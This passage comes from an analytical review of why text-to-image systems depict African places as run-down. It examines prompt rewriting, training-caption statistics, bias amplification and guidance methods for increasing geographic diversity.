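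Prompt revision complicates the paired test. Someone may change only "American" to "African", but the language model can then change twenty other words. If $u$ is the user's prompt, $r$ a possible rewritten version and $d$ visible disrepair, the chance of a run-down picture is

$$P(d \mid u) = \sum_r P(r \mid u)\,P(d \mid r).$$

The first factor depends on the language model and the second on the image model. A paired test of the whole product measures only the left-hand side, so it can show that the place name makes the pictures shabbier, but not which model causes this.

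### From five words to a picture

In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) entered the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna." OpenAI's language model GPT-4o expanded it from five words to 55, adding a "picturesque view" with St Stephen's Cathedral, the "grand" State Opera, "elegant baroque buildings" and busy streets with trams. The image model then drew the cathedral in the foreground and the opera house behind it, a view that doesn't exist in the real city.

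The user had not mentioned the condition of the buildings, but the language model added "grand" and "elegant", which largely determined it before the image model started work. If the language model tended to write "dusty" or "weathered" for an African city, the image model would draw a shabby street by following the prompt.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Aleksandra Urman and colleagues, includes an African example of the same kind of addition, though only as text. The request to DALL-E 3 was for a person doing sports in Egypt, and the rewritten prompt had the person running beside the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background under a cloudless sky. Nothing in it suggests poverty or disrepair, but it describes a tourist scene rather than an ordinary street, gym or football pitch.

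Users normally don't see the rewritten prompts. As Urman and colleagues explain, companies that return the rewritten text do so through their developer services, not on their websites, and users typically can't turn the rewriting off.

### The words added for each place

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects, including housing, transport, work and family life. They submitted each one in English with no place name, then in 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts. They collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

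The cosine distance between versions of the rewritten text with and without a place name measures how much the name changed it. The average distance was lowest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and next lowest for the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47, with the Middle Eastern and North African places close behind. The Western default therefore exists in the text as well as in the pictures. But Finland's position shows that a large distance is not a sign of disrepair here, just as it wasn't for images of Ethiopian offices.

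Language may account for part of the distance. The prompts for Finland were in Finnish or Swedish, while the default prompts and those for the United States were in English. In a smaller trial with Switzerland, however, rewriting added details such as fondue even when the researchers kept everything in English.

A second score measures how far the language model relies on the same few words for a place:

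$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}.$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Finnish prompts scored among the highest because words such as "snow" appeared whatever the subject, so flattening also affects rich countries.

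The African places were Egypt, Morocco and Cameroon, the only one south of the Sahara. The five most distinctive words for two of them, and for the United States, were:

| Place | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | tropical, africa, rainforest, fulani, bantu | plantain, tropical, african, palm, mango | african, tropical, vegetation, africa, wax |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque |
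| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid |

A galabeya is a long robe, koshary is a dish and a felucca is a sailing boat. The American words include several kinds of building and parts of a home, while the Cameroonian words mostly name plants, peoples or the continent.

The words "africa" and "african" may matter most. All three systems often added them to prompts that already named Cameroon. In tests by Hall and colleagues, naming a country instead of a continent usually made the pictures more varied. Prompt revision could undo some of that gain by adding the continent, though no one has compared pictures from the Cameroonian prompts with and without the added words.

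In the systems' top-ten word lists for Cameroon, the only word even loosely related to upkeep is Imagen's "mud", which could refer to a muddy road or a sound mud-brick wall. This is weak evidence that the rewriting left out disrepair, because the method could easily miss it. The score favours words that are common for one place and rare for the others, so "weathered" would rank low if a system added it for Cameroon, Egypt and India alike. Before counting, the researchers also removed words they considered filler, including "pristine", which describes how well kept something is.

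### How much the rewriting changes the picture

Urman and colleagues tested whether stereotypes in GPT-Image's rewritten prompts affect the pictures, since an image model might draw the same stereotypes from the original prompts. They gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that do no rewriting, FLUX.2 and a fast edition of SDXL. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

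The rewritten prompts led to more uniform pictures. The flattening score of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos became more common in pictures of Australia, as did pubs and cobblestones in pictures of the United Kingdom. Since the image model was the same for both versions, the rewriting must have caused the change.

India was a partial exception. The image models produced clichés such as bindis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Rewriting also made "unpaved" significantly less common in the descriptions. Unpaved roads are one of the features that made *GeoDiv*'s pictures of poorer countries look poor, so rewriting can apparently add a tourist cliché and remove a sign of poverty at the same time. This evidence covers only one word for one country, but it is a reason not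 to assume that rewriting makes pictures shabbier.

The experiment covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. African places were included only in a looser comparison of the commercial systems' rewritten prompts with their pictures, across all 31 combinations. On average, 33% to 46% of the twenty most distinctive words in the descriptions of the pictures were also among the top twenty in the rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image model, or from words in the prompts that ranked just below the top twenty.

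In the Vienna study, Liu and colleagues also compared the first landmark in each rewritten prompt with the one in the foreground of the picture, using 30 attempts per model. With DALL-E 3, the most common landmark, St Stephen's Cathedral, came first in 60% of the prompts and was in the foreground of 73% of the pictures. With only 30 attempts, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but GPT-4o showed a similar gap, and the prompts were also more varied than the pictures on the study's other measures. The image model seems to narrow the choice further.

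Newer models were not consistently more varied. To express variety as an effective number of landmarks, Liu and colleagues used a family of formulas from ecology, one of which is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pictures dominated by landmark $i$. GPT Image 1 drew the cathedral in 97% of its pictures, which gives an effective number of about 1.07. The newer GPT Image 1.5 did much better. DALL-E 2, the oldest model, came top on this measure, but a third of its pictures had no recognisable landmark, and its lead seems to depend on counting those as a category of their own. The study covers one rich and heavily photographed city, so it says little about what the same models would draw for Yaoundé.

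### Clothing as a stand-in for setting

The widest test of newer products by country is about clothing. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Abdulkareem Alsudais used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people of each nationality cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working from home. Each model produced one picture per activity for each nationality.

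Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. Among the World Bank's income groups, low-income countries had the highest share, at 53.3%, followed by lower-middle-income countries at 41.6%. Traditional dress was more strongly associated with region (0.43) than with income (0.28), on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Alsudais tested region and income separately, and many low-income countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, so some of the income effect may be a regional one, or the reverse.

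Gemini drew traditional dress in 25.7% of pictures, compared with 31.1% for DALL-E 3. But traditional dress was more strongly linked to region in Gemini's pictures (0.50, compared with 0.37 for DALL-E 3), and also more strongly linked to income. A lower overall rate can therefore hide a sharper contrast between countries.

Alsudais also examined the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3. The first version of the paper, which covered 208 nationalities and two activities, reported that the word "traditional" had been added to 88.46% of the cooking prompts, and the current version keeps that figure. The word appeared in 31.5% of the coffee prompts but under 1% of those about working from home. It appeared in 50.3% of the prompts that led to pictures of traditional dress and 16.6% of the rest.

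That comparison mixes the activities, so it partly reflects that cooking prompts attracted both the word and the clothes. The word also doesn't always describe clothing, as in a rewritten prompt for a Saudi couple that used it once for their dress and once for their food. Gemini's service returned no rewritten prompts, so the study can't show whether the same thing happened there.

Clothing is a poor guide to a building's condition. The region with the most traditional dress includes some of the world's richest countries, and a person in traditional dress may be standing in a new kitchen. The study has little evidence on settings beyond the words in DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts. Common additions included "rustic" and "wooden" for kitchens and coffee shops, and "modern" for home offices. The lists combine all the countries, so they don't show whether African kitchens were called rustic more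 often than Austrian ones. Rustic also doesn't mean dilapidated, though an image model might depict the two similarly.

*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* asks whether the activity in a prompt changes the picture at all. Sourojit Ghosh and colleagues compared pictures of, say, a person from Sudan with pictures of a person from Sudan cooking, hiking or at work. They used the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings, where a score near 1 means that the activity made little difference. The average was 0.81 for Sudan and 0.72 for Ethiopia, against 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia together. (The scores listed for Ethiopia's separate activities average about 0.68, which doesn't alter the contrast.)

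These scores come from SDXL. The paper includes only single pictures from DALL-E 3 for comparison, so the scores don't measure how often OpenAI's product behaves this way. It is also unclear how many pictures the scores are based on, since the main text gives 25 per prompt and the appendix gives two.

Ghosh and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the clothes barely change between pictures, and they saw white robes and turbans throughout the Sudanese pictures. But the embeddings cover the whole picture, so an unchanging background would also raise the score. For a person at home, the score was 0.91 for Sudan and 0.29 for the United States. The high Sudanese score could reflect repeated robes, repeated bare yards or both. Comparing the person and the background separately, as Sureddy and colleagues did for objects, would show which.

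The researchers also found that a word for a people can change the setting within a rich country. Stable Diffusion showed Americans and Australians working in what looked like offices, but when "Indigenous" was added to the prompt, it showed people working with sticks in rural surroundings. This is a judgement by eye, but it fits the earlier evidence that poor-looking surroundings don't depend on naming an African country.

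### Nigerian houses in Midjourney

None of these four studies scored the condition of buildings. An older test by journalists at Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, came closer. In 2023, they used Midjourney to draw a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food for China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 pictures for each combination, 3,000 in total.

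Rest of World reported that most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down, with peeling paint, broken materials or other visible disrepair. This describes dilapidation, not just poverty, and it is based on far more pictures than the two per prompt that Bianchi and colleagues printed. Rest of World counted some other things exactly, such as the 99 out of 100 Mexicans in a sombrero or similar hat, but it gave no exact number for the run-down houses, so "most" could mean 55 or 95.

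The houses for the other countries were also clichéd. Mexican homes were blocky and brightly painted, Indonesian ones had steep roofs and palm trees, and some Indian ones looked like temples. The American houses were gothic timber buildings that looked haunted, and houses drawn in that style often look run-down. Without a count of peeling paint in the American pictures, the test can't show how large the gap in disrepair was.

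The street prompts named capital cities. Pictures of New Delhi commonly showed rubbish and polluted air, while pictures of Jakarta often had modern skyscrapers in the background. The article reports no such details for Abuja, Nigeria's capital, so its evidence on Nigerian surroundings comes from the pictures of houses. It gives no version number for Midjourney, and the company didn't answer questions about its training data, so the result is best treated as a record of one product in 2023.

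### Testing products that change

Findings about proprietary products go out of date quickly. DALL-E 3 is no longer available, and GPT-Image-1.5 was due to be withdrawn less than eight months after Urman and colleagues tested it. Images 2.6 is newer than all the tests described here. A fault found in GPT-Image-1.5 is a reason to check Images 2.6 for the same fault, but does not prove that it persists.

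A product can also change during a study. Alsudais collected the rewritten prompts for cooking and football in early 2025 and those for the other activities late that year, and warns that OpenAI may have altered the rewriting in between. If so, that change could explain some of the difference between "traditional" kitchens and ordinary home offices. Running all the activities in the same week, in random order, would have avoided this problem.

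Researchers can also lose access to rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI, but around March 2026 its service began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt. Outsiders could still test the images, but they could no longer separate the two factors in the equation above.

Refusals also leave gaps in the test results. When Alsudais first ran the cooking and football prompts, OpenAI's service raised a safety flag whenever a prompt named South Sudan, so the first version of the study left the country out. DALL-E 3 also refused half or more of the political prompts for Russia and China, against fewer than 17% for English-speaking places, while Imagen 4 refused none. If a filter blocks the countries or subjects most likely to produce scenes of ruin, the remaining pictures will make the product look better than the underlying model. That may be an improvement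 for users, but researchers need to report the refusals alongside the scores.

Researchers may test a different setup from the one the public uses. Developers using GPT-Image-1.5 could choose which language model rewrote their prompts, and Urman and colleagues chose a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money. ChatGPT might have used a different model to rewrite the same prompts.

Outsiders can run paired prompts repeatedly to show what a product did with a place name in a given week, without seeing how the product works. If they save the pictures, the rewritten prompts and the date, others can score the pictures for disrepair even after the company withdraws the model. Repeating the same prompts every few months would show whether the gap between places is closing. Running the rewritten prompts on an open model gives some idea of whether the rewriting or the image generation is at fault,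 although the open model has its own associations.

Some of this work can be done without generating new images. Urman and colleagues have published the rewritten prompts, including 20 on housing for each combination of place and language. Researchers could count how often the three systems added words such as "cracked", "weathered" or "freshly painted" for Cameroon, Egypt and Morocco, and compare the results with those for the United States. Twenty texts per system is a small sample, but the counts would directly measure disrepair at the first stage, when the prompt is rewritten, even for products that no longer exist.

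## Where the association comes from, and whether it exaggerates reality

Prompt revision cannot be the original source of the run-down houses, because early versions of Stable Diffusion drew them straight from the user's words. Those versions learned from captioned web pictures that researchers can still search. They may have picked up the association because the collection contains too few African pictures, or because those pictures lean towards aid projects, tourist sights and bad news. People may also name an African country in a caption mainly when the scene strikes them as remarkable, which would leave ordinary African streets without a country label.

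### How few pictures name an African country

For *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu and colleagues searched Re-LAION and two other large collections for captions about 20 common things, taking up to a million English captions for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out any place name, the software fetched the ten closest matches from a database of places, and Gemini then chose the country. On 5,000 captions hand-labelled by the researchers, about nine in ten of the countries it chose were right, and it found about nine in ten of those it should have. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing, such as a family photograph whose caption mentions a house.

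African countries accounted for 3.8% of the captions that named a country, far below the continent's share of the world's people. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0%. In Re-LAION, the shares varied from one thing to another:

| Captions about | No country named | Africa | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.0% | 60.8% |
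| Cars | 66.8% | 2.6% | 47.1% | 30.7% |
| Roads | 41.3% | 4.3% | 27.4% | 42.0% |
| Shops | 48.6% | 2.7% | 32.7% | 32.2% |
| Offices | 79.1% | 2.0% | 44.6% | 25.0% |
| Kitchens | 83.0% | 1.7% | 57.2% | 25.8% |

The continents' shares leave out captions in the "no country" column, including those that name only a continent. Those captions are in that column because the researchers told Gemini not to guess a country from "Africa". The study therefore can't show which pictures go with "Africa" and "African", the words used in the best-known prompts.

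In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used a simpler method on an older LAION collection. They counted captions that contained a country's name or the matching adjective. None of the ten countries with the most pictures of people was African.

A shortage of pictures does not by itself explain disrepair in generated images. If a collection had only fifty pictures of Ugandan houses and all of them were freshly painted, a model would have no reason to draw peeling walls. Fewer pictures also don't always mean less variety. Re-LAION had 715 pictures of roads in Norway and 274 of roads in Mexico, but the pictures from Mexico were more varied because many of those from Norway were scenic views. A shortage makes a model depend heavily on what the few available pictures show. It may also lead the model to fill in a Ugandan house from other pictures labelled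 "Uganda", such as pictures of people in villages.

### Who takes the pictures, and where

Several older collections used to train image software took their pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For *Flickr Africa* (2023), Naggita, LaChance and Xiang searched the site for the names of 54 African countries and four European countries with populations close to those of African ones. They found 7,303 pictures with location data for Sierra Leone, which has 8.3 million people, and about 18 times as many for Switzerland, which has 8.75 million.

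The researchers sampled 2,000 pictures each for these four pairs of countries and checked where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners had taken about 2.7 times as many of the pictures as locals in Sierra Leone and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti, but 0.7 times as many in Switzerland and half as many in Finland. These figures are approximate because an emigrant visiting home counts as a foreigner.

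The locations also suggest that tourism influenced where the pictures were taken. Victoria Falls accounted for 44% of the pictures from Zimbabwe. Musanze, the base for visits to Rwanda's mountain gorillas, accounted for 37% of the Rwandan pictures, and Kasane, beside Chobe National Park, for 33% of those from Botswana. For Nigeria, however, the most common location was Ikoyi, a wealthy part of Lagos.

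A bias towards tourist sights would not necessarily make buildings look run-down, and two of the study's findings count against the idea that photographers seek out poverty. In most African countries, the pictures came mainly from areas of middling wealth by that country's standards, and the poorest areas supplied the fewest. Paid annotators also found little difference in basic content between the African and European pictures, with 78% of the African pictures and 79% of the European ones taken outdoors, for example. But the annotators were not asked about the condition of buildings, and a photographer in an area of middling wealth can still choose its most run-down buildings. Flickr is also only one of the sites from which LAION took its pictures.

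*The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on aid and entertainment. It argues that image models absorbed decades of charity appeals, tourist advertising and films, which makes stereotyped pictures of Africa predictable. It cites an analysis of 50 films made over a century, in which Africa appeared as a wilderness without towns, as an exotic colonial city, or as a city of poverty, corruption and violence. It adds that some African communities act out the image of an "unspoiled" village because visitors want to see it.

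This commentary measures neither the training data nor the generated pictures. Of the stereotypes it describes, pictures of urban misery would more plausibly lead to cracked walls and rusted roofs than safari pictures, which would put a giraffe in the background.

Girrbach and colleagues found some evidence for the part about misery. They had a vision-language model describe the people in LAION-400M, then looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. For women whom their software labelled as Black, "poverty & hunger" was among the twenty most strongly associated topics. The method is noisy, since "curling" and "volcanic eruption" ranked higher. The result also covers Black women in any country and gives no information about the buildings around them.

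Property adverts should make generated African houses look less run-down, because landlords have every reason to show a house at its best. One of the example house captions that Basu and colleagues print is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent", which refers to a suburb of Kampala. If such adverts make up much of the African material on houses, the worn houses that Stable Diffusion draws must come partly from other kinds of picture. Sorting the African house captions into adverts, travel, news and charity would show how likely this is, but no one seems to have done it.

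### When a caption names the place

People tend to mention in a caption what they find unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions for LAION pictures of mechanics gave the person's gender for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men.

The same habit with places would distort what a model learns from a country's name. An agency might label a photograph of a tidy office in Lagos "business meeting" and one of a muddy lane "street in Nigeria". Suppose that half the pictures taken in a country show worn buildings, and that captions name the country for 80% of the worn ones and 20% of the sound ones. The share of worn buildings among the labelled pictures is then

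$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 80\%,$$

although no one photographed worn buildings more often than sound ones.

Four in five office and kitchen captions name no country, so this effect could be large. It is hard to check, because someone would have to work out where the unlabelled pictures came from. Basu and colleagues tried two programs that guess a location from the picture alone, and the better one agreed with the caption's country for only 20% of kitchens. The effect may be weaker for houses, since a property advert names the place whether or not it is remarkable.

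Ferreira thinks the model then exaggerates further, overstating whatever sets a marked group apart beyond what is in its training data. He points out that language models also overdo harmless features, such as the distinctive traits of a dialect. He concludes from this that the cause is technical and that filtering out hostile material will not remove the exaggeration.

His own experiment offers little evidence about places, because it did not vary place names or examine the condition of any building. He had ChatGPT write short scenes about judges, pastors, poets and rappers, generated 80 pictures from them with DALL-E 3, and recorded the race and gender of the main figure himself. All the judges and pastors were white men. The only non-white poet appeared at a "cultural festival", which fits the idea that a marked setting changes who appears in the picture.

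The support for the claim that models exaggerate what is in their training data is also weak. Ferreira cites Bianchi and colleagues, who compared pictures with real-world statistics but did not examine the training data. He also cites Seshadri and colleagues, who traced most of the apparent exaggeration to the way researchers measure it.

### The case that the pictures are accurate

The gap in a paired test may be what an accurate model would produce. Repairs cost money, and average incomes in most African countries are far below those in the United States, so a house picked at random in Ethiopia is probably more likely to show wear than one picked in Ohio. On this argument, a model given only the word "Ethiopian" should use that information, just as it should use the word "Finland" when it draws a winter scene. Drawing the two houses in equally good repair would hide a real difference, as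 FLUX.1 does with its spotless Nigerian villas. Residents' ratings also fit this view, since people generally found the pictures more like home when the prompt named their country.

The argument is correct that a difference between "African" and "American" pictures in a paired test does not show that either set is wrong. But lower incomes justify only a difference of a certain size.

Suppose half the homes in a country are sound and half are worn, but 95% of the generated homes are worn. In a richer country, 10% of both the real and the generated homes are worn. The share of worn homes really is 40 percentage points higher in the first country, but the pictures show a gap of 85 points and leave out nearly all of that country's sound homes.

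Average income also can't explain why Stable Diffusion drew huts when asked for an African man's mansion, because the average household's wealth doesn't affect what a rich man's house looks like.

Replacing the invented figures with real ones requires a count of homes in disrepair. Housing surveys are the obvious source, provided they record upkeep and not only building materials, crowding or sanitation. None of the studies of generated houses discussed here uses survey data on the condition of homes in sub-Saharan Africa. Basu and colleagues compared captions with the number of households in each country and found that 47.5% of countries had less than two-thirds of the house captions expected. This comparison shows whether a country has enough pictures of houses, but not what condition the houses are in.

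Photographs are a partial substitute, although GeoDE underrepresents the poorest homes, Dollar Street overrepresents them, and image search favours flattering pictures. If generated houses looked more worn than Dollar Street's homes for the same country, that would be strong evidence that the model exaggerates, whereas houses that looked no more worn than GeoDE's would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Raters could run this comparison now, using the same checklist of visible faults for the generated images and both datasets.

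### When a mismatch looks like exaggeration

A model can exaggerate compared with the world or compared with its training data, and the two are easy to confuse. Let $w$ be the share of real homes that are worn, $t$ the share among training pictures whose captions match the prompt, and $g$ the share among generated pictures. Then

$$g - w = (t - w) + (g - t).$$

The people who took, published and labelled the pictures account for the difference between the share of real homes that are worn and the share in labelled pictures. The model accounts for any further increase in generated pictures. If 50% of real homes are worn, compared with 80% in labelled pictures and 95% in generated ones, the collection accounts for 30 percentage points of the excess and the model for 15.

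The difficulty lies in choosing which captions match the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues showed how much this matters in a study of gender and jobs. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 four short prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt. They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

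$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|,$$

so a positive result means that the model moved further from an even split than its training data.

The average amplification was 12.57 points at first. But many of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did, and they did so more often for the less common gender. Excluding those captions reduced the figure to 8.66, and also limiting the comparison to captions worded much like the prompts reduced it to 4.35. When the researchers used the original training captions as prompts, it was 0.68. That figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. For the captions that did not, it was 2.05. Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short prompts with more detailed captions.

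This applies to place names only in part. The prompt "a house in Nigeria" and the captions used for comparison both name the country, so the place causes no mismatch, but the condition of the house can. People may often add words such as "luxury" or "four-bedroom" when they caption well-kept houses, which would leave a larger share of worn houses among the plain captions. If 93% of the houses with plain captions were worn, the model's own contribution in the example would fall from 15 points to 2. The bias could also run the other way if people often write "abandoned" or "derelict" for ruined houses. Plain captions would then have a smaller share of worn houses than captions overall, and a comparison with all captions would hide some of the model's exaggeration. No one has measured which habit is more common.

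Either way, a user who types the short prompt gets 95 worn houses in 100, in a country where half the homes are sound. The choice of captions affects only how much of the excess comes from the collection and how much from the model.

There is some evidence that the model itself contributes to the association. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures were fairly realistic but covered almost none of the real variety. Although they had limited the comparison to captions of at most ten words or word pieces, they warn that richer captions may still explain part of the gap. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more disrepair. The researchers describe that effect only for Indian cars, and they judged it by eye.

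A high guidance scale could produce such a shift even in a model that had learned the true rate. Suppose that the model has learned that 20% of houses are worn when no place is named and 50% when the prompt names a certain country. The odds of a worn house are then 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. In an idealised case, guidance of strength $\lambda$ changes the odds to

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{1/4}\right)^{\lambda} = 4^{\lambda - 1}.$$

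The result is the true 50% with $\lambda = 1$, 80% with $\lambda = 2$, and about 94% with $\lambda = 3$. Real image generation follows this rule only loosely, and the small remainder in the study of occupations suggests that the effect can be modest. Still, when $\lambda$ is above 1, even a model that has learned its data perfectly can exaggerate the associations in that data.

Girrbach and colleagues suspected a similar pattern for gender, with majorities in the training data becoming larger majorities in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Counts of how often each word appeared with pictures of men or women predicted about 64% of the variation in the model's gender bias across words. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few pictures paired non-white people with each word. Tests of African place names would probably also have too few pictures.

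Some of the association may also come from CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published. Even a complete search of LAION could therefore miss part of the source.

### What would decide the question

It is well established that African pictures are scarce in the LAION collections and on Flickr. Foreign photographers are known to dominate Flickr's pictures of a few countries. Three other causes are plausible but have not been measured for buildings: charity and news pictures may be common among pictures whose captions name African countries, people may leave the place out of a caption when a scene looks ordinary, and models may overstate marked categories. No experiment has linked any of these causes to the worn houses in generated images. Training two small models on the same collection, one of them without its charity and news pictures of Africa, would directly test the effect of the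 choice of subject. Removing African pictures at random instead would test the effect of a shortage.

The case for exaggeration is strongest where the pictures are nearly uniform. In the generated pictures that Sureddy and colleagues inspected, more than 90% of the African cars were dirty and rusty. That would be accurate only if nine in ten real cars on the continent were too, which is hard to believe, although no one has counted. For houses, there is better evidence that Stable Diffusion leaves out ordinary buildings in sound condition than that it exaggerates the share of run-down ones by any particular amount.

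Researchers could settle whether the association exaggerates reality for a given country and model by using one checklist to score disrepair in three sets of pictures: photographs of homes chosen at random from a census list, training pictures with captions close to the prompt, and generated pictures. Similar rates of disrepair in all three would support the view that the model reflects reality. A higher rate in the training pictures than in the real homes would show that the training collection exaggerates disrepair, and a still higher rate in the generated pictures would show that the model adds to the exaggeration. Re-LAION is open to researchers, so they could score the training pictures straight away. The random sample of homes would take the most work, because someone would have to visit and photograph each one.

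## Attempts to correct the images, and what a correct image would be

No one has retrained an image model without its charity and news pictures to see whether African houses come out in better repair. But people trying to fix the pictures usually change one part of the system at a time, and the results give some evidence about the cause. They disagree about what a better picture would look like.

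### OpenAI's measures for DALL-E 2

In 2022, OpenAI changed both DALL-E 2's training data and its handling of prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered out violent and sexual pictures, about 5% of the collection. The filters affected women more than men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less frequent. To compensate, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether each remaining picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave the picture the weight

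$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 4, as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

The weighting restores the balance of the original collection, including any link between African place names and worn buildings. OpenAI described fixing the original bias as a separate and difficult problem. The weighting could also strengthen that link. If the filter for violence removed many pictures from countries at war, similar pictures that got through, perhaps of damaged streets, would count for more. OpenAI published no figures for place names.

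OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced the change to prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A New Scientist article reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI modified the prompts. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports a similar adjustment to ChatGPT's prompt revision, also to vary the people shown.

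A measure like this doesn't correct how houses and roads are depicted. "A house in Nigeria" doesn't trigger it because the prompt describes no person, and "an African man standing next to a house" doesn't because it already gives the man's gender and origin. Even when the measure applies, the added words describe people. This fits what Bianchi and colleagues saw in DALL-E after the change, when adding "Africa" to a prompt still brought in signs of poverty. Varying the people may even make the surroundings worse, because if the software adds "African" to "a man standing next to a house", the new word may change the house too.

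### Guiding the picture while the model draws it

Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, left both the prompt and the model alone and intervened during drawing. Their method uses the Vendi Score, which estimates how many genuinely different pictures a set contains. For $n$ pictures, software compares the CLIP embeddings of every pair and puts the similarities in a table $K$, in which each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself. The score is an effective number of the kind *GeoDiv* uses,

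$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr),$$

with the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ in place of the shares of pictures at each level. Two identical pictures score 1, two unrelated ones score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4.

The program draws one picture at a time and keeps the finished ones in memory. At every fifth step of removing noise, it estimates what the current picture will look like when finished, $\hat x$. It then adjusts the direction in which the picture is changing:

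$$\nabla \log p(x \mid \text{prompt}) + \alpha \nabla \mathrm{VS}(\hat x, \text{memory}) - \beta \nabla \mathrm{VS}(\hat x, \text{photographs}).$$

The term with $\alpha$ pushes the new picture away from earlier ones. The term with $\beta$ pulls it towards real photographs of the same kind of object, usually two. Without those photographs, the pictures varied more, but some had unrealistic shapes and colours or turned into black-and-white film shots.

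Askari Hemmat and colleagues compared the results with GeoDE's photographs, using the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the F1 score). Africa had the lowest score before the change, 0.322, and still had the lowest afterwards, but it had risen to 0.444. A later paper, by Dall’Asen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance*, replaced recall with the stricter coverage score. The gains shrank, and some disappeared:

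| Method | Worst region, with recall | Worst region, with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.322 | 0.346 |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model | 0.354 | 0.301 |
| Steering away from the region's name | 0.401 | 0.344 |
| Pushing pictures apart, no photographs | 0.356 | 0.312 |
| Pushing apart, with two photographs | 0.444 | 0.412 |
| Pushing apart, with four photographs | 0.437 | 0.357 |
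| Chamfer guidance, four photographs | not tested | 0.469 |

Africa usually scores lowest, but not in every row. With two photographs, the Americas scored lowest on the stricter measure, so Africa must have scored at least 0.412.

On the stricter measure, pushing the pictures apart without photographs made them worse, so forcing the model to vary its pictures is not enough to make it draw ordinary African scenes. The photographs accounted for most of the improvement. In the original study, they raised the worst region's score to 0.427 even without the push for variety. These photographs came from all over the world, and using ones from the matching region instead changed most scores by only 1% or 2%. Real cars and cooking pots in Africa evidently look enough like those elsewhere for a foreign photograph to help, and the model can draw them once something counteracts the effect of the place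 name.

Askari Hemmat and colleagues also noticed that cars and cooking pots in the African pictures looked less dilapidated, though they did not count how many. Some objects became larger and more central, which left less room for unrepresentative backgrounds, so the surroundings may have improved partly because the pictures showed less of them. In a small study with people in five countries, participants chose the guided pictures as closest to real photographs in variety 1.44 times as often as the unguided ones.

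Dall'Asen and colleagues' own method, Chamfer guidance, drops the memory of earlier pictures. For a set $X$ of photographs and a set $Y$ of generated pictures, both as embeddings, it reduces

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\min_{y \in Y}\|x-y\|^2 + \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\min_{x \in X}\|x-y\|^2.$$

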